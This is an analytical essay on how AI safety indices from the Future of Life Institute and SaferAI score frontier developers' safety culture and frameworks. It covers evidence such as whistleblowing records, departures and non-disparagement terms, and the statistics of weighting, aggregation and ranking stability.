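SaferAI also assesses culture, but only through what developers write in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 12 developers. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each score with quotations. Risk culture is one of six topics under governance, alongside decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency.

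SaferAI gave xAI 50 per cent for risk culture and 75 per cent for speak-up culture, based on short passages in xAI's framework. xAI's published average on the Future of Life Institute's whistleblowing scale was 1.0 out of 10, or 10 per cent.

Both scores can be reasonable because the raters were answering different questions. xAI has stated that its employees have whistleblower protections that let them report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. This statement deserves considerable credit from a rater checking whether a developer has made a commitment to speaking up, but it helps answer only a few of the 29 detailed questions another rater might have about how the system works. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI 3 out of 10 for information on external reporting and 0 on 21 of the other items.

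The number of questions alone can therefore produce a large gap. A company that fully meets three requirements out of 29 scores about 10 per cent, but the same three facts might earn it 75 per cent on one broad criterion. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that written commitments may not reflect practice.

The Future of Life Institute's own scores for xAI have also changed sharply. In July 2025 it gave the company 6 out of 10 for AI-specific protections, the highest score among the seven developers it then covered, and 10 for exempting safety reports from non-disparagement agreements. In 2026 xAI got 0 for both. Either the company dropped these protections or the raters judged its evidence differently, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

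None of these numbers measures what happens when an engineer at xAI objects to a release. A leak in July 2025 provides a little evidence about how staff there handle concerns. Anonymous insiders leaked documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. People who trust their employer's internal channels have less reason to contact a journalist. But one leak about privacy is too little to support a score of either 10 or 75 per cent.

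### Non-disparagement agreements

A non-disparagement agreement forbids departing employees from criticising the company, often in exchange for severance pay. A developer that gives up these agreements accepts that anyone who leaves may embarrass it. Giving them up is harder to fake than a policy, since any former employee with a copy of the contract can expose a false claim to have done so.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former staff who disparaged the company. OpenAI removed the clauses and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, but according to the Future of Life Institute, leaked documents later showed that he had approved the wording. Within about two months, a co-founder of Anthropic disclosed that Anthropic had also been using non-disparagement terms in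 its severance agreements. He said the company had started removing them and would not enforce them against former staff who raised safety concerns.

These changes are better evidence than a new policy document, but OpenAI changed its terms after the press had exposed them, and Anthropic announced its change after seeing what had happened to a competitor. Legal pressure can also prompt such changes. In 2024 a judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the American labour regulator, ruled that the separation agreements Meta had presented to more than 7,000 employees in its 2022 layoffs were unlawful. A developer that had never used such agreements, or had dropped them before anyone complained, would provide stronger evidence of its priorities.

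The remaining restrictions also affect what outsiders hear. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where it and the employee have both agreed to one. It said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but allow reports to regulators and within the company. Under these terms, a former employee could warn a regulator without the people who compile an index finding out.

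### Departures

Safety researchers who resign in protest give up a salary and often a chance of more equity, which makes such a protest expensive to fake. They have also seen how the company makes decisions, so their stated reasons for leaving can reveal things that no published document would.

Most of the examples with known dates are departures from OpenAI. William Saunders, who studied what happens inside models, resigned in February 2024 and said that the company's leaders were not adequately addressing catastrophic risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. In May Jan Leike, who co-led a team on controlling future systems, wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure within hours and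 cited similar concerns. In October Miles Brundage left, OpenAI dissolved the team he had led, and his former colleague Rosie Campbell left after him.

These departures are serious evidence about OpenAI in 2024, but they are not independent of one another. Krueger announced hers soon after Leike's, and Brundage's exit prompted Campbell's. Some people also have other reasons to leave, such as Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and left at the same time to start a competing company. Statements about specific facts, such as Leike's complaint that his team did not have enough computing power, are the most useful because other insiders can confirm or deny them.

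A simple count of protest departures is a poor way to compare developers. The number the public sees is roughly

safety staff × share who leave over safety × share of those who speak publicly.

Suppose developer A has 300 safety staff, 4 per cent of them leave over safety in a year, and half of those speak out, so the public sees six departures. Developer B has 100 safety staff and loses 15 per cent of them over safety in the same year, but only a tenth of those speak out because the rest fear losing their equity, so the public sees one or two. A appears to have the bigger problem, even though B's safety staff are leaving over safety at nearly four times the rate of A's.

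Adjusting for headcount does not fix this, since the visible departures are 2 per cent of A's safety staff and 1.5 per cent of B's. The compiler also needs to know how free people are to speak. Otherwise, a developer that releases former staff from non-disparagement terms will look worse for doing so. One remedy would be to contact everyone who has recently left a developer's safety teams, including those who never spoke to the press, and ask what they signed.

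Company size also affects comparisons of whistleblower cases. The Future of Life Institute notes that its cases for Google and Meta come from the whole company, not only the AI teams. The Meta cases include Frances Haugen, who in 2021 gave thousands of internal documents to Congress and the financial regulator, and Arturo Bejar, who testified in 2023 that leaders had ignored evidence of harm to teenagers on Instagram. Both cases are relevant to how Meta's leaders respond to bad news. But Anthropic has no social network, so counting these cases against Meta in a comparison of AI developers partly penalises Meta for running other businesses.

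### Retaliation claims and leaks

Because punishing one employee silences others, a well-founded retaliation claim is among the strongest evidence of a poor safety culture. An employee who brings one may face legal fees and have difficulty finding another job. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a claim is well founded because the company nearly always has another explanation for its actions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, says OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for sending board members a memo about security gaps, but OpenAI says he had leaked confidential information. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind has told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies.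 Outsiders usually cannot tell who is right, and a record of accusations will include some false ones.

Court decisions help to separate stronger claims from weaker ones. Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager, in March 2022 after he challenged a company paper on the use of AI in chip design. In July 2023 a California judge refused to dismiss his claims of wrongful dismissal and retaliation, which allowed them to proceed but did not prove them. A London tribunal dismissed all three claims by a senior sales employee who said that Google had made her redundant for reporting a manager. Both cases are in the institute's collection on Google. A compiler should record how far each claim has progressed and give little weight to those that have failed.

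The subject of the complaint matters too. The sales employee had reported a manager for making sexual boasts to clients, and reviewers held against Alibaba its 2021 dismissal of a woman who had accused her manager of sexual assault. How a company treats such complaints gives some indication of whether its staff dare to raise others, but it is weaker evidence of whether an engineer could delay a model. The Alibaba case also falls well outside the 24-month period in the institute's description of best practice.

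DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no publicly reported retaliation cases. Some of the panel's reviewers gave weight to this clean record, while others found little to evaluate. The second view is better, at least for the two Chinese companies, because China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so employees there who suffer retaliation have less reason to make it public.

Leaks are similarly ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute treats few public leaks as a good sign, reasoning that staff are resolving problems internally, but fear can also stop leaks. In January 2025 Meta's head of information security warned employees that the company would discipline or fire leakers, and Meta soon confirmed that it had fired about 20 people. If leaks from Meta then became rarer, that would not show that its culture had improved.

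### Open letters

Employees who sign an open letter risk their standing with their employer, so a letter can reveal concerns that they would not otherwise express in public. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees, together with people from other developers, signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked for an enforceable right to disclose AI risks without retaliation or broad confidentiality agreements. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Their anonymity may be more informative than the number of signatures, because it suggests that they expected to suffer for speaking openly.

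When Brundage left the company a few months later, he wrote that some colleagues believed speaking up had serious consequences and that only some people could risk it. He thought people nearly always overestimated those consequences. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fear was justified, but even unjustified fear can keep people silent.

Counting signatures is misleading for much the same reason as counting resignations. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition after Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the company's ethical AI team, left in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. (Google says that she resigned, and she says that it fired her.) The petition shows widespread anger, but signing is less risky when 2,000 colleagues have also signed. It also suggests that many people at Google felt able to criticise their employer under their own names, whereas a lack of signatures at another company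 could mean either that staff are content or that they are afraid to sign.

Employees still publish such letters. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Compilers including it in a later edition should distinguish criticism of the signatories' own employers from a call for new industry-wide rules, which an employee might sign with the employer's approval. They could also check what share of each developer's current staff signed by name and whether those people still work there a year later. If they do, the letter is evidence in the company's favour.

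### Safety staff and money

Researchers are expensive to hire, so the number of people working on safety should indicate how much a developer is willing to spend on it. The Future of Life Institute asks each company for this figure but seldom gets it. In 2025 xAI told the institute that it had three people whose work combined long-term safety research with improvements to its models, and one person on product safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, refused to answer in 2025 but said in 2026 that its safety centre had at least ten technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams or research topics but gave no totals.

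Even if every developer reported its total number of safety staff, the totals would need careful interpretation. A developer can raise its count without hiring anyone by relabeling engineers who stop a chatbot from producing embarrassing answers as safety staff. That work is useful, but any company with customers would pay for it. The institute asks developers to separate immediate product safety from research on future risks, and xAI's answer shows how easily the two can mix. A large developer will also have a larger safety team than a small one even if it cares less about safety, so the share of technical staff who work on safety is a better measure than the total.

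Changes over time can reveal more than either figure. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded two safety teams, one led by Leike and Sutskever and the other by Brundage. The company may have cut its safety work, or it may have moved the same people to other teams. To find out, an outsider would need to know where the staff went and how much computing power they had before and after.

Announcements about money are harder still to interpret. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society from the risks of AI. In March 2026 it committed to investing at least $1 billion of this within a year. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much will go to AI safety. Much of the money will pay for work outside OpenAI, such as independent testing, and the foundation's spending does not give the company's own safety researchers more influence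 over launch dates.

### Legal structure

Some developers have adopted legal forms meant to stop profit from overriding safety. The useful test is whether someone with no financial stake in the company can block a dangerous but profitable decision.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A separate trust, whose five members have no financial interest in the company, can choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. This arrangement requires investors to give up some control, which a mission statement does not. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change it. OpenAI has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. It had planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control but dropped that plan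 in May 2025, partly because of public opposition.

A company can easily adopt or drop benefit corporation status. xAI registered as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation in April, and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, but continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025. An index that gave credit for the legal form and relied on the company's own description would have scored xAI incorrectly for a year. Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral are all conventional for-profit companies, so an index cannot use legal form to distinguish between them.

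Who holds authority inside a developer is often more relevant than its charter. Stelling and colleagues found a detailed description of a dedicated risk executive only at Anthropic, which scored 75 per cent on that criterion, against a median of 0. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0 for internal audit. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI because its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the agreement of top executives. These arrangements are only written rules, but staff can quickly tell whether managers follow them, so false claims about them are riskier than vague statements about values.

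Even legal power may not hold up when someone uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within a week, and three independent directors resigned afterward. A law firm's review later found that his conduct had not required his removal, so the board may have made the wrong decision. But anyone who had scored OpenAI's structure a month earlier would have given it credit for the board's power to remove the chief executive, which turned out to be much weaker than it looked.

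## How indicators are combined into one score

The compiler of an index must turn a developer's policies, test results, court cases and resignations into one number. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its ten steps can be reduced to six main decisions: choosing a concept, selecting indicators, putting them on one scale, weighting them, combining them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

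### The concept and the indicators

What an index is meant to measure determines which facts count and which companies it covers. SaferAI rates written safety frameworks, so it covers the 12 developers that published one after promising to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It cannot rate DeepSeek or Mistral, which have none. The Future of Life Institute grades safety practice in general, so it can give both companies an F for lacking a framework and still assess the rest of their work. It selects developers of the most capable models, partly from a public leaderboard, and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

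A developer may reject the concept altogether. Mistral came last in the July 2026 edition and, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, replied that the index does not suit its approach to developing AI. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. One indicator is whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company can hardly do after releasing the whole model. But openness explains only part of the result, since Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and scored more than twice as high. Mistral could also have published a safety framework whatever kind of model it releases.

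Compilers also need indicators that outsiders can check. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani sets out unusually explicit rules for an AI Pluralism Index, which scores how far the people affected by AI can influence its development. A practice counts only if it leaves a durable public record and changes someone's authority, procedures or obligations. A company gets no credit for an advisory board unless it publishes the board's charter, members, meeting frequency and output. These rules reduce the rater's discretion, but they exclude practices that leave no public record. The Future of Life Institute similarly has no indicator for spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

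SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used everything a developer had published. Stelling and colleagues now read only the safety frameworks, because using everything can favour large companies, which publish more than small ones, and because a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. The drawback is that a developer gets no credit for a good practice that it describes only in other documents.

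### Signs of a trait and parts of a total

An infection raises a patient's temperature and also causes aches and tiredness. These symptoms tend to appear together because they have the same cause. Statisticians call this reflective measurement, since the indicators reflect an underlying trait. In its simplest form,

xᵢ = λᵢT + eᵢ,

where T is the trait, xᵢ is an indicator, λᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to the trait, and eᵢ is everything else that affects it. If all the quantities are in standard units and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two indicators is λ₁λ₂. Two indicators with strengths of .8 and .7 should therefore have a correlation of .56. An indicator that is unrelated to the others probably does not measure the trait, and the compiler should consider dropping it. Safety-climate questionnaires rely on this model, which is why their designers use factor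 analysis and Cronbach's alpha.

A household's wealth works differently. It is the sum of savings, property and other assets, less debts. A family with large savings and no house may still be rich, so a weak correlation between savings and property is no reason to leave either out. This is formative measurement, in which the indicators make up the total:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each w is a weight. Dropping property from the sum would change what "wealth" means, however well savings predicted it.

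Whether indicators have to correlate depends on what the compiler claims the index measures. An index of safety practice can include both watermarks on AI-generated images and rewards for people who report flaws, even if companies that do one are no more likely to do the other. Someone who treats the same index as evidence of safety culture claims that the indicators share a common cause, and a lack of correlation would count against that claim.

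Across the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, the published grades for the six domains have an average correlation of about .85. The correlations range from .60, between risk assessment and current harms, to .97, between existential safety and information sharing. A single underlying trait might explain this, but so might money, since rich companies can afford to do more of everything. The reviewers could also be responsible, because a reviewer impressed by a company's testing may grade its governance more generously.

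The four dimensions of SaferAI's ratings correlate less, at about .60 on average. Risk governance and risk analysis correlate at only .37, so a framework with clear lines of authority often has poor thresholds for dangerous capabilities. However, the Future of Life Institute, unlike SaferAI, includes four developers with no safety framework, which do badly in most domains and so raise its correlations. With only nine and 12 companies, the correlations are also too imprecise to establish whether a single trait exists.

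### One scale for everything

Nobody can sensibly add a number of testing days to a yes or no answer. A common solution is min–max scaling:

scaled value = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Suppose three developers allow outside experts 5, 10 and 30 days to test a model before release. Under min-max scaling, the middle developer scores (10 − 5) / (30 − 5) = 0.2. If the 30-day developer then cuts its testing period to 15 days, the middle developer's score rises to 0.5, even though its own testing period hasn't changed. Both AI indices grade against fixed standards, so one company's score does not depend on another's.

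For counts, Mushkani uses a logarithm, so that each further item adds less:

s = log(1 + c) / log(1 + r), up to a maximum of 1,

where c is the company's count and r is a high reference value, the 95th percentile of all the counts. If r is 20, a company with five published consultations gets 0.59, one with ten gets 0.79 and one with 20 gets 1. A company can't gain much by holding dozens of trivial consultations.

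The compiler also has to decide how to treat indicators with no evidence. Mushkani calculates each score three ways, counting unknown indicators as 0, leaving them out, and counting them as 1. In the pilot results, OpenAI scores 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20 when he leaves the unknowns out. But he found evidence on only about 40 per cent of the indicators for OpenAI and 28 per cent for Anthropic. If these shares were the same in all four parts of the index, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, so OpenAI's apparent lead could easily disappear with more evidence.

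### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute leaves most of the scaling and weighting to expert judgement. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey that they emailed to the companies in April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The staff arranged the evidence in sheets that put the companies side by side, and added notes on Chinese regulation, the European Union's code of practice and American state laws.

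Seven reviewers from universities and non-profit organisations then gave each company a grade from A+ to F for each domain, without grading the individual indicators. The grading sheets described what each grade required, but reviewers decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7 and so on down to 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores, so each domain has a weight of one sixth however many indicators it contains. The last column of the table shows the weight each indicator would have if reviewers treated all indicators in a domain equally.

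| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each, if equal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

The indicator on reporting culture and whistleblowing track record, which comes closest to measuring safety culture, would count for 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24 of the total, or about 4 per cent. A developer that went from an F to an A on it would gain only 0.17 points overall. The indicator would count for even less if its domain contained more indicators, although the evidence would be the same.

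In practice, reviewers may give one indicator much more weight than the others. Suppose a developer deserves an A for its legal structure, an A for publishing its whistleblowing policy, a B for the quality of that policy and an F for its treatment of whistleblowers. A reviewer who weights the four grades equally would give it (4 + 4 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 2.75, or roughly a B−. Another reviewer might think that a record of punishing staff makes the policy nearly worthless, and count the F as half of the score. With the other half split equally among the remaining grades, the score would be 1.83, or roughly a C−.

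The second reviewer has a good point, which would be hard to build into a fixed formula. Discretion also makes the index harder to game, because a developer cannot calculate which indicator would raise its grade with the least effort. But outsiders can't tell whether a low grade came from the evidence or from the reviewer's priorities. A single reviewer may also weight the indicators differently from one company to the next.

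The published letters lose some information. Anthropic has a C+ for risk assessment, a B− for current harms, a B− for safety frameworks, a D+ for existential safety, a B for governance and a B+ for information sharing. These average

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55,

but its published score is 2.66. The likely reason is that the institute averages the reviewers' numbers first and then rounds down to a letter. xAI's overall score of 0.65, for example, is an F even though it is much closer to a D−, which is worth 0.7. (The rounding is not entirely consistent, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the text.) If domain grades follow the same rule, Anthropic's six letters could stand for any overall score from 2.55 to nearly 2.90.

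Rounding affects the weakest companies most, because F covers everything from 0 to just below 0.7. Mistral's five Fs and a D− average 0.12, but its published score is 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given it better than an F in a domain where the published grade is F. Averaging the letter grades also puts Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, 0.68 to 0.57, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead, 0.88 to 0.87. The published scores are therefore better than the letter grades for comparing companies.

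### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI assesses frameworks on 65 criteria, each with a checklist of what the framework should contain. The possible scores for each criterion are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it does not mention the subject, 25 if it addresses it partly with few details, and 75 if it covers it in substantial detail with minor gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

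One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two more checked all the scores for consistency, and the team discussed disagreements until few remained. This probably removed mistakes, but it doesn't measure how closely two raters would agree if they scored separately. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

The criteria sit inside groups, which sit inside the four dimensions. A criterion's share of the total is the product of the weights at each level. The criterion on covering the risks described in the literature is half of its group, which is 40 per cent of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total:

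0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 5 per cent.

The criterion on using adversarial testing results to improve risk models is three levels down in the hierarchy and counts for 0.6 per cent of the total score, compared with an average of 1.5 per cent across the 65 criteria.

Anthropic's score for risk identification shows how the parts add up. It gets 50 per cent for covering known risks and 25 for explaining which risks it left out, so its average for known risks is 37.5. It gets 0 for looking for unknown risks. For risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could cause harm, its weighted score is about 28.5. The three groups have weights of 40, 20 and 40 per cent:

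0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4, published as 26 per cent.

Anthropic also scores 21 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, 41 for risk treatment and 49 for risk governance. The average of the four is 34 per cent, the highest of any developer. OpenAI follows with 33, and Cohere is last with 8.

These scores look low partly because the criteria come from industries that have managed risk for decades. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. A developer could therefore improve a great deal by copying its competitors, but even the best current practices together fall well short of the standard.

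Because the weights and reasons are published, readers can easily check the ratings, and developers can see exactly what to fix and how to gain points with little effort. Rewriting one passage so that the score on a criterion with a 5 per cent weight rises from 25 to 50 would add 1.25 points to the total, more than the gap between Meta, at 21 per cent, and Google DeepMind, at 20. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable raters may disagree about whether a passage merits 25 or 50.

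### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Both indices use arithmetic means, which let a developer make up for a weakness with a strength somewhere else. The main alternative is the geometric mean. With weights that add up to 1, the two formulas are

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ.

Suppose developer A scores 3 for testing and 3 for security, while developer B scores 5 and 1. With equal weights, both have an arithmetic mean of 3. A's geometric mean is also 3, but B's is 2.2, because multiplying the scores penalises uneven results. If B's security score were 0, its geometric mean would be 0 whatever its score for testing.

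In the AI Safety Index, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all have an F in existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. If an F counts as 0, a geometric mean of each company's grades would give all six an overall score of 0. Anthropic would get 2.45, OpenAI 2.05 and Google DeepMind 1.87, slightly below the arithmetic means of their grades.

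This result depends heavily on the exact value of an F, which the letter grades don't show. If the reviewers' scores for Meta in that domain averaged 0.3, its geometric mean would be 0.96, compared with 0.54 if they averaged 0.01. A small disagreement among reviewers near the bottom of the scale would therefore change the result more than a full letter grade in any other domain.

The geometric mean makes sense where one failure can defeat every other precaution. For example, excellent testing is no protection if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards. But the compiler also needs to be confident in the lowest score. Reviewers have little evidence about which existential safety plans would work, because the plans concern systems that do not exist yet, so a compiler might reasonably refuse to let a low score in that domain cancel out the other five. The arithmetic mean also has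 the advantage of rising when a company improves in any domain, whereas the geometric mean stays at zero as long as any score is zero.

A compiler can use both approaches by publishing the average together with minimum standards. Mushkani recommends that organisations buying AI systems do this, setting a minimum for a supplier's overall score, for its score on each part of the index and for the amount of evidence available. For a few criteria, SaferAI uses a third rule, which is to take the higher of two scores. A developer with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks if it commissions strong external ones, because either method would achieve the aim.

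### Weights and actual influence

An indicator's weight can be very different from its influence on the ranking, which also depends on how widely its scores vary and how closely they correlate with the other indicators. If every developer had the same security score, security would have no effect on their order, even with a weight of 50 per cent. In *Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?* (2013), Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli warn that people read weights as measures of importance.

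One way to calculate it is to divide the variation in the total score among its parts:

share of variation = w × covariance of indicator and total / variance of total,

where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions a weight of 25 per cent. Applying the formula to the published scores, risk governance accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation between developers, risk treatment for 31, risk identification for 20 and risk analysis for 17. Governance has nearly twice the influence of risk analysis, because its scores run from 7 to 49 per cent while those for risk analysis run only from 5 to 28. One of the 65 criteria, which requires a fully numerical limit on acceptable risk, has a weight of 2.3 per cent and no influence on the order at all, since all 12 developers score 0.

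In the same calculation on the AI Safety Index's letter grades, existential safety accounts for 11 per cent of the variation, although its weight is 17 per cent. The Future of Life Institute includes this domain because it considers planning for existential risks urgent, but the domain separates the companies least, since six of the nine have the same grade.

Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure how much of the variation in the total one indicator alone can predict. If the relationship is a straight line, this is the squared correlation between the indicator and the total. For information sharing and the published overall scores, it is about .96, so someone who saw only how openly each company communicates could reproduce the overall ranking almost exactly. For current harms, which mostly covers how models perform in tests and what damage they have done, it is .68. The two measures give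 different results because the second also counts the variation a domain shares with the others.

Compilers should publish the influence of each part next to its weight. Otherwise, readers may assume that the domain the designers consider most urgent also does the most to separate the companies' scores. Compilers need not adjust the weights until every part has equal influence. If no company has a credible plan for existential safety, their scores in that domain should be equally low, and a larger weight would only magnify small differences between them.

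Compilers should then test the result by changing the choices they were least sure of. Mushkani proposes leaving out one part of the index at a time, varying the weights and having two people score a sample of the evidence. SaferAI publishes all its scores, so outsiders can try other weights on them. They can do much less with the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, particularly if their colleagues receive money or computing power from the companies. Publishing the grades without names would protect reviewers almost as well and let readers see how far the reviewers disagreed.

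### The interests of the scorers

People who build an index usually want to change something. The Future of Life Institute describes its purpose as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It also campaigns, and on its home page it invites visitors to "take action" under the slogan "Fighting for a human future".

Two of its 37 indicators involve the institute itself. One is whether the company completed the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

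The survey indicator is easier to defend because the institute publishes the answers, so a company that replies gives everyone more information. But replies can already raise a company's grades in other domains, as Google's did for whistleblowing, so the indicator partly counts the same behaviour twice. A company might also answer every question from a regulator but decline to fill in a campaign group's form. If the indicators within the domain are weighted equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add 0.07 to the overall score. That is small, but it is more than the 0.01 by which Z.ai, which replied, leads Alibaba, which did not.

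The statement is harder to justify as an indicator of practice. Supporters of its use can argue that a company willing to accept a ban on its own most ambitious product puts safety first. However, a careful developer might oppose the ban because it expects less careful competitors to ignore it. That developer would then lose marks for a disagreement about policy. The institute could avoid this problem by leaving endorsements out of the grades and reporting them separately.

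The reviewers grade the companies, which limits the institute's influence, but the institute chooses the indicators, gathers the evidence and appoints the reviewers. It selects them for expertise and an absence of conflicts of interest, though some have strong public views. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the indicators is how companies engage with proposed safety laws. Such views do not disqualify a reviewer, since people who study a danger closely often want something done about it. A strict panel may also lower every company's grade without changing the ranking. The risk of bias is greatest where reviewers have campaigned against a particular company on the matter they are grading.

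SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped to write the safety framework of G42, a developer it rates. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes. G42 comes third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal that three of the paper's six authors helped to write, so SaferAI worked on the standard, one of the frameworks and the scores.

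There is a reasonable case for SaferAI advising companies whose frameworks it also scores. Few people know how to write a good safety framework, and an organisation that wants better ones should help when a company asks. But G42's framework may have scored well because SaferAI's advice was good or because its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for, and readers cannot tell which from the total score. One criterion is whether every danger threshold has a matching description of the security it requires. G42 gets 90 per cent on this criterion, the highest score of the 12, while OpenAI gets 10 per cent. Readers of the ranking could compare the two frameworks to judge whether so large a gap is fair, but few will. SaferAI could ask someone outside the organisation to score G42.

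The two indices are also not fully independent of each other. An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) included SaferAI's weighted criteria and scores for five developers. In 2026 the institute's reviewers did their own scoring but still used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence. If the two organisations agree about a company's safety framework, it may be because they looked for the same things in the same documents.

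## How stable the rankings are

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index lists among its key findings that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and that xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A developer's rank can change because the company changed, but also because a reviewer left the panel, the compiler added an indicator, or the scores were so close that almost any change would have reordered them. The published figures are detailed enough to test some of these explanations.

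### From one edition to the next

The Future of Life Institute scored seven developers in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. The table gives each developer's overall score, with its rank in brackets.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) |
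| Meta | 1.06 (5) | 1.10 (6) | 1.32 (4) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (6) | 1.12 (5) | 0.88 (5) |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 (8) | 0.87 (6) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (7) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (7) | 1.02 (7) | 0.47 (8) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (9) |

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree by comparing every pair of developers:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

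Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if half the pairs of developers have switched order. The eight developers scored in both December and July 2026 form 28 pairs. Five of these switched, so tau is (23 − 5) / 28 = 0.64.

That figure combines two different results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their order and stayed well ahead of the other five developers. Among those five, five of the ten pairs switched order, which gives a tau of 0. The December order was therefore no better than chance at predicting which of two lower-ranked developers would be ahead in July. If the top three had stayed on top and the order within each group had been random, the expected tau would still have been 15/28, or 0.54, because 15 of the 28 pairs consist of one of the top three and one of the other five.

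The lower five were easy to reorder because their December scores ran only from 0.98 to 1.17. That 0.19-point range is smaller than the gap between neighbouring letter grades, which is at least 0.3 points. Scores had moved slightly more between July and December 2025 (0.26 points on average, compared with 0.22 in the following months), but only one of 21 pairs of developers switched order in that period (tau 0.90). The four lowest developers' July scores spanned 0.86 points, so DeepSeek could gain 0.65 points without overtaking anyone.

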